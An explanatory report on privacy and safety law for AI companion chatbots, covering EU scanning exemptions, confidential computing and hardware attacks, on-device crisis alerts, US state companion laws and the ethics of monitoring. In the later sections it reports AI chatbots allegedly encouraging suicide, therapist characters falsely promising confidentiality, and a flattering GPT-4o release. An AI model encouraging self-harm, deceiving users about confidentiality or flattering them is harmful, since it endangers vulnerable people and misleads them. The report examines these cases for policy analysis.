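Voluntary scanning needs an exemption from the EU's rules on the confidentiality of communications. The previous exemption expired on 3 April 2026, and a new one, adopted in July, lasts until 3 April 2028. *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". France accepted the text but objected that this wording was "very broad", according to *Voting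 result* (Council of the EU, 2026).

The permanent law is still under negotiation. By June, negotiators had settled almost everything except detection, according to Tar's *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (2026). At least nine countries want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming (an adult approaching a child online for sexual abuse), according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and require that they target particular users and be approved in advance.

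The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well, but that is now in doubt. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council, to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan on users' devices. The talks are due to end on 8 December, but the two sides are still far from agreement. If the talks fail, the July exemption stays in force.

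Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, set out stricter rules on 16 November in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). Large platforms will have to look for new abuse images as well as known ones, but only in what users share publicly. Martin reports that Ofcom said it had no power under the Online Safety Act to regulate devices. But section 121 of the Act lets it order a company to use accredited software to find abuse images in private messages. The accuracy standards for that software came into force only in September, and Ofcom has not announced that any tool meets them.

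Neither dispute is directly about AI companions. The EU's exemption covers "interpersonal" communications, so it probably doesn't apply to a conversation between a person and an AI. But lawmakers who want to monitor private companions or protect them are likely to borrow from these arguments.

### How far a companion chat resembles a private message

A messaging company can deliver messages without reading them, but a hosted companion's model has to read a message in order to answer it. The model is therefore one of the two endpoints, and whoever runs it can normally read everything. Encryption between the phone and the server keeps out strangers on the network but not the provider. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it is far too slow for everyday use with a large model.

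In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel and colleagues (2024) examine the use of AI assistants in encrypted messaging apps. They recommend running the AI on the user's device wherever possible. If a message has to leave the device, no third party should be able to see it, and the system should use it only to answer that user's request. They also think a company shouldn't advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if an AI service receives the messages by default. By that standard, users learn very little when a provider calls an ordinary hosted companion "encrypted".

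Judging a conversation is also much harder than recognising a picture. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) explains that errors increase when scanners move from known images to new ones, and again when they try to detect grooming in text. In the July exemption, the European Parliament and Council of the EU allow a company to report a match with a known image straight away, but require a person to confirm a new image or suspected grooming first. Software that scans text may look only for suspicious patterns and must not be able to work out what the conversation is about. A crisis detector that followed this rule would be useless, because it has to understand the meaning of what someone says, such as why they have given away a possession.

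Apple's threshold of 30 matches wouldn't help much either, because it relies on errors being independent. A classifier that mistakes a novelist's suicidal character for the novelist will repeat the mistake in every chapter, and could reach 30 matches within a week.

Encrypted messaging has another safeguard that companions lack, since the person who receives a harmful message can report it. If a man sends a child sexual messages on WhatsApp, the child or a parent can report them, and WhatsApp then receives the reported messages in readable form. A companion chat has no second person to do this. The user can report the companion's bad replies, but someone planning an attack won't report himself, and his intended victim doesn't know the chat exists. This is a reason to want more automatic detection in companions than in messaging.

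Automatic detection can also intrude less on privacy in a companion chat than in a messaging app. A messaging scanner examines a conversation that only two people could otherwise read. A companion already processes every word, so a safety check that runs alongside it reveals nothing new to anyone, as long as the result stays on the device or inside the sealed cloud system. The objections in *Bugs in our Pockets* begin to apply when the result is sent to anyone else.

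### How sealed processing works

Confidential computing, the technology behind services such as Incognito Chat, uses processors that encrypt their own memory and keep the rest of the server's software out. An exchange with a companion would go like this:

1. When the server starts, its chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing even one character of the code would change the fingerprint.
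2. The chip signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and a fresh encryption key. It signs with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The user's phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint appears in a public log of approved software. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the message with the key from the statement. Only the software in the sealed zone can decrypt it.
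5. The model writes its answer inside the zone, which encrypts the answer and sends it back.
6. The software erases the message and the answer.

The signed statement, called an attestation, proves which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. If the approved program copied every chat to the company, the phone's check would still succeed. Somebody has to read the program to check for this, and the user has to trust that they did. Similarly, the phone can't observe the server deleting data and can only confirm that the server runs a program that is supposed to delete it.

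### Four products

The best-known systems of this kind come from Apple, Meta, Google and Confer. Meta's Incognito Chat runs on the company's Private Processing system.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Meta Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute | Confer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | June 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | December 2025 |
| Main use | Apple Intelligence requests too large for the device | AI features in WhatsApp, including Incognito Chat | AI features on Pixel phones | A general chatbot |
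| Hardware | Apple's own chips | AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips | Google's own AI chips and AMD processors | Commercial servers with sealed zones |
| What remains after a session | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A history encrypted with the user's key |
| How outsiders can check it | Apple publishes the software of each release and a tool for testing it | A public log of fingerprints; outside audits | An outside security review | Published source code that outsiders can rebuild and compare |

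Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders inspect a large commercial system, and it offers up to $1 million to anyone who finds a serious flaw. It promises to publish each version of the software within 90 days of logging it, so a bad version could run for up to three months before outsiders see it. Confer's approach is easier to verify because anyone can build the program from the source code and check whether the fingerprint matches.

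Confer also comes closest to what a companion needs. The other three suit short tasks, such as summarising messages, and keep nothing about the user afterwards. With Confer's arrangement, a companion could store years of memories on a server that can't read them. The phone would unlock the relevant ones for each conversation, but a user who lost the key would lose the memories too.

### A classifier that can release only an alert

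The safety classifiers inside Meta's sealed zone can refuse or block, but they don't alert anyone. A classifier there could send an alert that the user agreed to in advance. Its program would contain one fixed message, such as "Please check in on your brother", and no code for sending anything else about the chat.

The sealed program can't identify whose sister to contact, because Apple and Meta route requests through an outside company that hides the user's internet address. They do this so that nobody can direct a particular person's messages to a server they have tampered with. The simplest solution is for the program to return a hidden flag with the companion's reply, which prompts the user's phone to send the alert. The provider then learns nothing, but the alert has the same limits as one from a detector on the phone. Alternatively, the phone could include the sister's encrypted number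 with each message, and the sealed program would use it only when the score crossed the threshold. Whoever delivered the text would learn that the sister had received an alert, and she could tell whom it was about.

A server can run a far better classifier than a phone can. But no trained person would read the chat before an alert went out, so most alerts could still be false. A large model inside the sealed zone could review the chat instead, although two language models can easily misread the same joke.

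As with a detector on the phone, the user could also agree to let a person see the last few messages after a flag.

Sealed hardware makes it easier to learn how often the detector is triggered. If 100,000 phones send randomised answers, the estimated number of flagged users has a margin of error of about 500. A sealed program could count the flagged users exactly and add a small random number to the total before releasing it, so nobody could work out whether a particular person had been flagged. With a standard amount of noise, the published total would be within three of the true count 95% of the time.

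### Who controls the rule

A yes-or-no alert reveals very little of a conversation, but it can be about any subject. The same channel that reports "this user may be suicidal" could report "this user is planning an abortion" or "this user criticised the government". Only control over the rule that triggers the alert limits what it can report.

The provider has that control by default, because it writes the software and adds each version to the log. Outsiders can notice a change only if the fingerprint covers the classifier, the threshold and the list of permitted recipients. If the program loaded the threshold from a separate settings file, the provider could lower it and every phone's check would still succeed.

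Publishing the classifier would let researchers test whether it wrongly flags, for example, teenagers who write in slang. It would also let people practise getting around it. Such evasion matters little for alerts that users have chosen for their own protection, but a good deal for detecting planned violence. A provider might therefore want to show a violence classifier only to auditors, whom users would have to trust.

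Requiring a second signature would make the rule harder to widen. Phones could be set to reject any version that an independent body, such as a suicide prevention charity, had not also signed. The provider would then need that body's agreement to fix a bug or add a new category of alert.

A government could still put pressure on both. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in Britain, after reportedly receiving a secret government order to provide access. A public log makes such an order harder to carry out secretly, because the changed software has to appear in it, but it doesn't stop a law from openly requiring the change. The EU talks show how quickly governments can start bargaining over scope, since some want to cover only known images and others want to include new images and grooming. Alerts could likewise start with suicide and then expand,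 since few politicians would want to argue against adding planned school shootings.

That addition might be justified, since reporting a user without their consent is easier to defend when they have a credible plan to kill someone than when they are in despair. But the user would then have a detector that works against them, with the error rates of a classifier looking for a very rare danger. The addition would also break the promise that "only an agreed alert" leaves the sealed zone.

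### Attacks on sealed hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken sealed zones, sometimes using only software. In these attacks, a program running on the same chip measures tiny differences in timing or exploits a processor flaw, and gradually works out the secrets inside. The Foreshadow attack of 2018 extracted keys from Intel's version of the technology. Manufacturers can usually fix such flaws with an update, and phones can reject servers that lack it.

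Physical attacks are harder to prevent. In 2025 several academic teams bypassed the protection by attaching cheap equipment between a server's processor and its memory. One attack, TEE.fail, needed less than $1,000 of equipment and obtained keys that chips use to sign their attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one, and the user's phone would send it messages the attacker could read. Intel and AMD generally don't promise protection against people who can open the machine.

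That exception is a problem because the provider, which users want to keep out of their chats, owns the data centre. An outside hacker would have to get into a guarded building, whereas the provider could send a technician. Hiding which server handles which user helps, since someone who wanted one person's chats would have to tamper with many machines. Users of sealed processing still have to trust the provider not to attack its own hardware, but they are protected from employees who have a database password, a more likely danger for most people.

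An eavesdropper may also learn something about a conversation without breaking the hardware. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time, and in November 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that the size and timing of the encrypted pieces can reveal the topic. Providers can add padding to hide the pattern, and a companion that runs on the phone doesn't send this traffic.

An attacker who breaks into a system that stores nothing can read conversations only from then on, not the years of chats that an ordinary companion's database may hold.

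## Companion and mental-health app law when there is no server

A company that can't read its users' chats may still have legal duties towards those users. Companion chatbot laws place most of these duties on the operator, the person or company that makes the chatbot available. The provider is the operator of a hosted companion. If the companion runs locally, the operator may be the app's publisher, several people who each supplied a part, or nobody.

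### What California's SB 243 requires

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that responds adaptively in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The definition depends on what the system can do, regardless of how the company markets it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 1119* (2026), therefore counts ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots.

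The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, game characters that can't discuss mental health or sex, and stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship. It has no exemption for free or open-source software, or for software that runs on the user's device.

An operator is anyone who makes a "companion chatbot platform" available to a user in California. The law defines such a platform only as one on which users can engage with companion chatbots, which leaves open whether it needs a server. But the law also mentions access through an application, a browser or "any other format", which suggests that an app on a phone is enough.

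The operator may not let a companion talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include showing a crisis line to a user who expresses suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish its details online. The law doesn't require a human reviewer or an alert to anyone else, so a phone can do everything the law requires during the conversation.

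If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. An operator that never learns its users' ages has none of these duties.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs.

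### Counting crisis referrals

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports will cover 2026. Operators must also describe their protocols in the reports, but must not include anything that identifies a user.

A publisher can't produce this count of notices if nothing leaves the phone. If what phones send doesn't depend on whether a notice appeared, the publisher receives the same data whether its app has shown no notices or a million.

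But the phones don't have to reveal their individual counts. Suppose one phone showed two notices and another showed one. The phones agree on a random number, say 418, which the publisher doesn't know. The first phone adds it to its count and sends 420. The second subtracts it and sends −417. The publisher adds the two messages and gets the correct total, 3, but neither message reveals a count. A real system would combine thousands of phones and need a way to handle those that drop out. It would still miss phones that never go online.

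The randomised answers described earlier would fit the law less well, because SB 243 asks for the number of notices and doesn't mention estimates.

A publisher relies on the notices the phone issues to meet its duty to have a suicide protocol. It can therefore hardly report a count of zero on the grounds that the phone, rather than the publisher, issued them.

### The app publisher, the model developer and the user

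| | Publisher of a finished local app | Publisher of open weights | User who assembles a companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an operator under SB 243? | Almost certainly | Probably not, if it publishes only weights | Probably not, if only they use it |
| Suicide protocol | Can build it into the app | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |
| Duties towards known minors | Apply if the publisher knows; unclear if only the app does | Probably none | Probably none |
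| Annual count of referrals | Needs some data from phones | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |
| Lawsuits under SB 243 | Injured users can sue | Unlikely to succeed | The user would have to sue themselves |

The publisher of a finished app supplies the model, the chat window and usually the character, so it clearly makes a companion available. The law is less clear about copies already on people's phones. The operator must either "maintain" its protocol or keep the companion from engaging with users. If the publisher goes out of business, the copies keep running with whatever crisis notice they contain. A court would have to decide whether a protocol that nobody updates is still being maintained.

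The definition requires a system with a natural-language interface, so a developer that publishes only model weights probably isn't an operator. If the developer also runs a demonstration chat page for the model, it may well be an operator for that page. A hobbyist who publishes a one-click installer containing a model, a chat window and a girlfriend character looks much like the publisher of a finished app, even if they charge nothing.

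The volunteers who write a program such as SillyTavern are harder to classify. Their program can't respond without a model, but once the user adds one, the user engages with the companion through the program, so it comes close to the law's definition of a platform. An app store that offers a complete companion might also "make it available" in the ordinary sense. SB 243 doesn't exempt stores, although it would be odd to expect a store to write a suicide protocol for every companion it lists.

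Read literally, SB 243 could make a user who assembles a companion both its operator and its user. They would then have to publish a protocol for their own benefit and report to the state how often their computer had shown them a helpline. A court would probably avoid that result by reading the law to require that the operator and the user be different people. Under that reading, a father who sets up a companion for his daughter on the family computer might still be an operator, since SB 243 has no exception for families.

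### Adam's Law and the device's age signal

In September 2026 California added stronger rules for children in SB 1119. The state named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice on it, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI supported the law.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) now defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available, without mentioning a platform. This makes it harder for an app's provider to avoid the law by arguing that the app isn't a platform. The operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. If an operator excludes minors, most of the other duties don't apply.

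By default, the companion must not remember earlier conversations with a child or send push notifications, and it must stop after an hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so nobody can change them for a child if a local app has no accounts. Adults who use an app that doesn't check age would get the same limits, so a fully anonymous companion would not remember earlier conversations with any user.

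Once an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law lets it choose between notifying a linked parent and giving the child a quick way to reach a crisis line "directly through the child user's device". Lecher's report that operators must alert parents leaves out the second option. A local app could offer the crisis line without telling anyone. But its publisher never sees the chat, so it never makes the required determination itself, and the law doesn't specify whether a classifier on the phone can make it on the publisher's behalf.

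SB 1119 also gives hosted providers a new reason to keep chats. If the operator has notified a parent, or knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. The law doesn't require an operator to create records, so a local publisher would have nothing to keep. Under the June draft, operators would have deleted children's chats within 48 hours by default. The final law stops the companion from using old chats by default but doesn't require the company to delete them.

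SB 1119 repeals SB 243's three duties towards known minors. Under California's usual schedule, the repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027. For those six months, operators will apparently have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break. The repeal does resolve a complaint from TechNet, an industry group, that the two laws would impose different reminders on the same chat.

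Under AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, operators will determine a user's age mainly from a signal from the user's device. A parent enters the child's age when setting up a phone or computer. The operating system then tells apps only whether the user is under 13, from 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. An app requests this information when the user downloads and opens the app.

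The signal suits local companions because the app can apply a child's settings on the device without anyone reading a chat. But it depends on someone entering the right age, and a teenager who sets up their own laptop can enter a false one.

It also depends on having a company to hold responsible, as ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026) points out. Many versions of the free operating system Linux have no company behind them. In August, California's legislature passed AB 1856, which would exempt them from the age-signal duty. CyberInsider reports that the bill followed complaints from Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and still needed the governor's signature.

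Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* explains that the bill exempts Linux by leaving distributors of freely modifiable software out of the definition of an operating system provider. That wouldn't necessarily release the volunteers behind an open-source companion app from the separate duty to request the age signal, but an exempt Linux computer might not send one. SB 1119 then requires the operator to use the age check that California requires for addictive social media feeds, which a volunteer project may find much harder to run.

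### New York and the other states

New York has had a companion law since November 2025, and its wording fits local apps better than California's. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, nobody may provide an AI companion unless the companion itself "contains a protocol" for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. This duty doesn't depend on the publisher seeing real conversations, and a regulator could check compliance by installing the app and typing test messages to see whether the referral appears.

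In October 2026 New York went much further for minors. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists the twelve kinds of feature that the new law forbids. A chatbot may not imply that it has a personal relationship with a child, express emotions as a human would, or flatter them. It also may not use what a child told it about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. These bans would leave very little of an AI companion. The law restricts the use of the child's information, so storing it on their own phone wouldn't exempt the companion.

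The law also protects users whose age the operator hasn't checked. Until the attorney general issues rules, operators may accept a user's claim to be a minor, but not a claim to be an adult without further evidence. They must offer at least one way to check age that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and they must delete the data collected for the check immediately afterwards. A publisher could run the check on the phone, as Replika does. But an age that someone typed in when setting up the phone might not be enough, so an app that relies on California's age signal could still break the law in New York.

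Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill's text gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date, as do *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) and *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse), but Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave June 2027.

Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 also take effect on 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes Washington's definition of a companion as similar to California's, so the same questions about local apps are likely to arise there. Both laws let individuals sue, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that they also cover designs meant to keep people using a companion. LaCasse reports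 that 12 states had passed chatbot safety laws by July 2026.

### Australia, China and the European Union

Australia places duties on several kinds of company. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require online services to keep sexual and self-harm content from children, including content from companion chatbots. Separate codes cover app stores and device makers. The Online Safety Act defines these online services as ones whose material people access over the internet. A companion that writes its replies offline may therefore fall outside the code for services, while the store that supplied the app still has duties. A standard on illegal material, in force since December 2024, also covers websites that distribute AI models.

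China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, are the hardest to reconcile with a local companion. The draft of December 2025 required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence. If a user clearly said they intended to kill themselves, a human had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact, which is impossible when the chat never leaves the phone. The draft also required app stores to check that companions had passed their safety assessments, so a publisher could have trouble distributing a fully private app. It applied to services offered to the public, so it would not cover someone running a model for their own use.

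The EU's AI Act treats the finished system and the model separately. Since August 2026, chatbot suppliers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies wherever the model runs. An open-source licence doesn't exempt suppliers from it, or from the ban on AI that causes serious harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age or disability.

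Developers of open-weight models avoid some of the EU AI Act's paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the Act. People who use an AI system for purely personal purposes have no duties as its users. The Act doesn't require AI companions to have a suicide protocol.

A separate EU directive on defective products may matter more after an injury. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a server or a phone, and it covers medically recognised psychological harm. A publisher can be liable if it fails to supply a safety update that was within its control. Free and open-source software is exempt only if supplied outside a commercial activity.

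| Law | Where the main duty falls | Effect on a local companion | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operator of the platform | Covers finished apps; the referral count needs data from phones | In force; reports from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Operator of the chatbot | Covers finished apps, mainly those open to minors | Signed; most duties from July 2027 |
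| California AB 1043 | Device's operating system, app store and app | Gives the app an age range | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| New York's 2025 law | App, which must contain the protocol | A local app can comply | In force |
| New York's 2026 law | Operator, which must check age | No exemption for local apps | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 and Oregon SB 1546 | Operator | Probably similar to California | Start 1 January 2027 |
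| Australia's codes | Online service, app store and device maker | Store and device duties remain if the app works offline | In force |
| China's rules | Service provider and app store | Human takeover, as drafted, would need a connection | In force |
| EU AI Act | Supplier of the system; separately, developer of the model | Must make clear that it is an AI | Disclosure duty in force |

### When a claim makes an app a medical device

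Companion laws mostly apply to chatbots based on what they can do, whereas US medical-device law depends more on what the maker says the product is for. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intention largely from advertising, store descriptions and similar statements. The same test applies whether the software runs on a phone or a server.

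A publisher can therefore change an app's legal status by changing one sentence of its advertising. An app advertised as helping you "relax after work" is a wellness product and normally needs no FDA approval. If the publisher advertises the same app as a treatment for depression, it becomes a medical device, and the publisher may need clinical evidence before selling it. The FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules against simple apps that fall between these categories, such as one that gives people with diagnosed anxiety a daily coping technique.

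This leaves most companions outside device law, even though people use them in crises. It could also penalise publishers for being open about safety. California requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts and to publish their protocols. A publisher that advertised that its app could diagnose suicide risk might be making a medical claim. Describing the feature as a prompt to seek help would be legally safer, but it would tell users less about how well the detector works.

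On 6 November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices based on generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorised. Members considered a hypothetical chatbot that treats adults with depression, first on prescription and then without one. They discussed what evidence it would need and how it should be monitored after release. The committee advises the agency and can't make rules.

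A therapy device that runs locally would make that monitoring harder. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that they learn about, but a publisher that cannot see the chats would learn of them only from users, families or doctors. A developer that releases a general model and makes no medical claims is unlikely to be a device manufacturer, even if someone else adapts it for therapy.

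### Limits on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for some other support. They may not let it make treatment decisions by itself or talk to clients therapeutically. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

The ban probably also applies to a company that sells an offline app as a therapist, because it mentions therapy offered through "Internet-based artificial intelligence" only as one example of a forbidden service. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so an ordinary companion may remain legal even if its users treat it as a therapist.

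A chatbot can also make a claim that its publisher never made. The therapist characters on Character.AI, for instance, promised users confidentiality that the company didn't provide. A California law in force since January 2026 partly addresses this by forbidding AI systems to imply, in advertising or in use, that a licensed health professional is providing the care. A publisher of a local app can test its own characters for this before release, but not the ones that users write at home. A user who tells their own companion to act as a psychologist hasn't deceived anyone.

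### The gap in health privacy law

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle data for them. It doesn't cover most consumer apps, although many Americans assume that federal law protects whatever they say about their health. If a woman tells a companion app that she has stopped taking her antidepressants, HIPAA usually doesn't apply, though it would limit what her doctor could do with the same information.

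Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, as it did with BetterHelp, and some health apps must notify users of a breach. Since 2023 California has applied its medical confidentiality law to apps that collect mental health information and market themselves as providing mental health services, so protection again depends partly on how a company markets its app. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers consumer health data more broadly and lets individuals sue.

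Even the publisher of a local companion can break the law, by promising that chats never leave the phone when some of them do.

SB 1119 may unintentionally disadvantage a therapy app that keeps everything on the phone. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companions from trying to diagnose or treat children, but exempts products designed for this purpose if they are regulated both as medical devices and under HIPAA. HIPAA probably doesn't cover a publisher that sells directly to families and receives no health data, so the publisher's therapy app might not qualify for the exemption even with FDA approval.

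### Placing duties on the app or its claims

A regulator can check some duties by examining the app, without anyone reading users' chats. A law could require every finished companion app to recognise a standard set of suicidal messages, show a working crisis line and apply child settings when the device indicates that the user is a child. Testers could buy the app and try it, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT. They would learn nothing about any particular user, but they could find a missing safeguard before someone needed it.

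App stores could help by refusing apps that fail such a test. Most phone apps come from two stores, so this could cover many people with little effort. It would help much less on ordinary computers, where people can install software from anywhere. It would also give Apple and Google more power over which companions people can have.

Legal duties that depend on a company's claims about its product are easy to check because advertisements are public, and they don't apply to general-purpose tools. But a company can avoid them by softening its claims, and a suicidal user is in the same danger whether the app is advertised as a "therapist" or a "friend". A law can therefore reasonably use claims to decide when to demand clinical evidence, but they are a poor basis for deciding which companions need a crisis notice.

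Open-source developers object instead that a volunteer who publishes a chat window has no revenue to pay for age checks or lawyers, and that anyone can delete a safeguard from a copy. If the original author could be liable for that copy, it would be sensible to stop publishing. EFF dropped its opposition to AB 1856 after lawmakers exempted open-source operating systems and abandoned a plan to extend the rules to websites. It still considers the age signal a threat to anonymity, privacy and security.

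A company could easily exploit an exemption based only on the licence by publishing its companion's code and charging for characters or support. The EU's product directive avoids this by basing its exemption on whether the software is part of a commercial activity. That test would exempt most volunteers but not a profitable company with an open licence.

Industry groups object mainly to cost and vague wording. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the American Innovators Network argued that the risk assessments and audits in the draft of SB 1119 would be disproportionately expensive for startups. TechNet complained that limits designed for companions would also apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. In New York, The Business Council made a similar argument about educational and research tools in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. Gluck, an analyst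 at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and the behaviour New York forbids begins.

California met some of these objections. The final law replaced annual risk assessments with one before the release of each new or substantially changed companion, dropped punitive damages, and exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. Most companion companies are far smaller than that, so the exemption probably covers many of the products the law is about. A small publisher of a local app would still have to assess each major update before releasing it. These assessments should catch some bad updates, but they could also delay one that fixes how the companion answers a suicidal child.

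## Arguments for and against unmonitored companions

A law can require a local app to show a crisis notice, but nobody outside the conversation will know that a crisis is happening. Some people see this as the purpose of a local companion and others as its main danger. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether monitoring saves lives, and partly about when one person may override another's choices.

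### A diary that answers

In September 2026 a Florida woman told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home (Constantin, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, 2026), and she was charged with making written threats. She had been using Claude as a diary, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026).

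If a user wrote in a notebook what she types to an AI companion, probably nobody else would know. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that companies should treat AI chats as private by default, because users don't publish them or address them to a particular person, and modern criminal law doesn't punish thoughts alone. Some laws against threats also apply only if another person receives or could see the threat, so it is unclear whether words typed to an AI count. A local companion is much closer to a diary than Claude is, because no company holds the text.

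Unlike a diary, an AI companion replies to its user. In a lawsuit against Google, a father alleges that its chatbot Gemini encouraged his son, Jonathan Gavalas, to kill himself so that he and the chatbot could "be together". The Family Online Safety Institute warns in *The AI Personalization Safety Debate* that a chatbot can mirror a vulnerable teenager so closely that it encourages self-harm.

This is a good reason to make the replies safer, which a publisher can do by testing the companion before release. It is a weaker reason to read users' conversations, although some faults appear only in use, as OpenAI found with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. A provider that detects danger may also fail to act on it. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes the Gavalas complaint, which alleges that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks but the company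 never restricted it.

### Adults who accept the risk

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may interfere with an adult's choices only to prevent harm to others. On this view, a lonely man should be free to choose an unmonitored companion even if it is bad for him, just as he is free to climb mountains alone. Many users of local models seem to agree. *Open AI in the Wild* collected 34 remarks about censorship from the forum r/LocalLLaMA, and 26 of them said that models shouldn't be censored. However, people who object to restrictions are more likely to join such a forum.

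Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people can adapt open-weight models to their own values, while a few companies decide what behaviour is acceptable when they control the models. For example, someone who wants a companion that will discuss death frankly could adapt an open-weight model without having to persuade a company to allow it.

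Mill thought a bystander may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the person knows the danger, the bystander may only warn them, unless they are a child, delirious or too agitated to think. People in a suicidal crisis are often too agitated to think. The crisis can be intense and pass within hours, and someone who turned off crisis detection a year earlier wasn't necessarily deciding how others should treat them during it.

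Not everyone who talks about dying is in that state. An adult with a terminal illness may have thought about it calmly for months, and a classifier would struggle to tell the difference. Mill's example also supports only a brief interruption, such as a direct question from the companion or a call from a friend, and gives much less support to a police visit that could end in a hospital stay.

An adult can resolve part of this conflict in advance by choosing, while they are well, who should hear about a crisis. Both hosted and local companions can offer that choice, so respect for autonomy doesn't rule out monitoring. But respect for autonomy is a reason against monitoring that the user never agreed to or can't refuse.

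### Protecting children

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to give chatbot companies a duty of care towards minors. Companies would have to prevent foreseeable harms, test their products for child safety and publish the results. The group points out that a company can quietly abandon voluntary safeguards.

Parents and experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) worried mainly about what companions say. One interviewee described a companion that suddenly held a young person in its arms after they mentioned wanting to draw. Others thought pet names such as "little cutie" could make grooming seem normal. Testing can catch such replies without anyone reading a child's chats.

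FOSI recommends processing the most sensitive data, such as signs of a child's emotions, on the device wherever possible. It reports that state policymakers fear constant emotional monitoring will make young people less willing to express themselves. It also cites a 2022 Center for Democracy and Technology finding that six in ten students are uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts online when they are monitored.

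A child who uses a local companion loses the chance that an adult outside the conversation will notice a crisis. Children can't accept this risk for themselves as adults can, so someone else has to decide for them, and a hostile parent may decide badly.

### Threats to other people

Mill's argument doesn't give anyone a right to plan a murder in private. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan* (2026) describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT how he would kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI's software detected the plan, and the company reported him to the FBI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, he said he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun and would wait for her outside her gym. He pleaded guilty to three charges and avoided prison.

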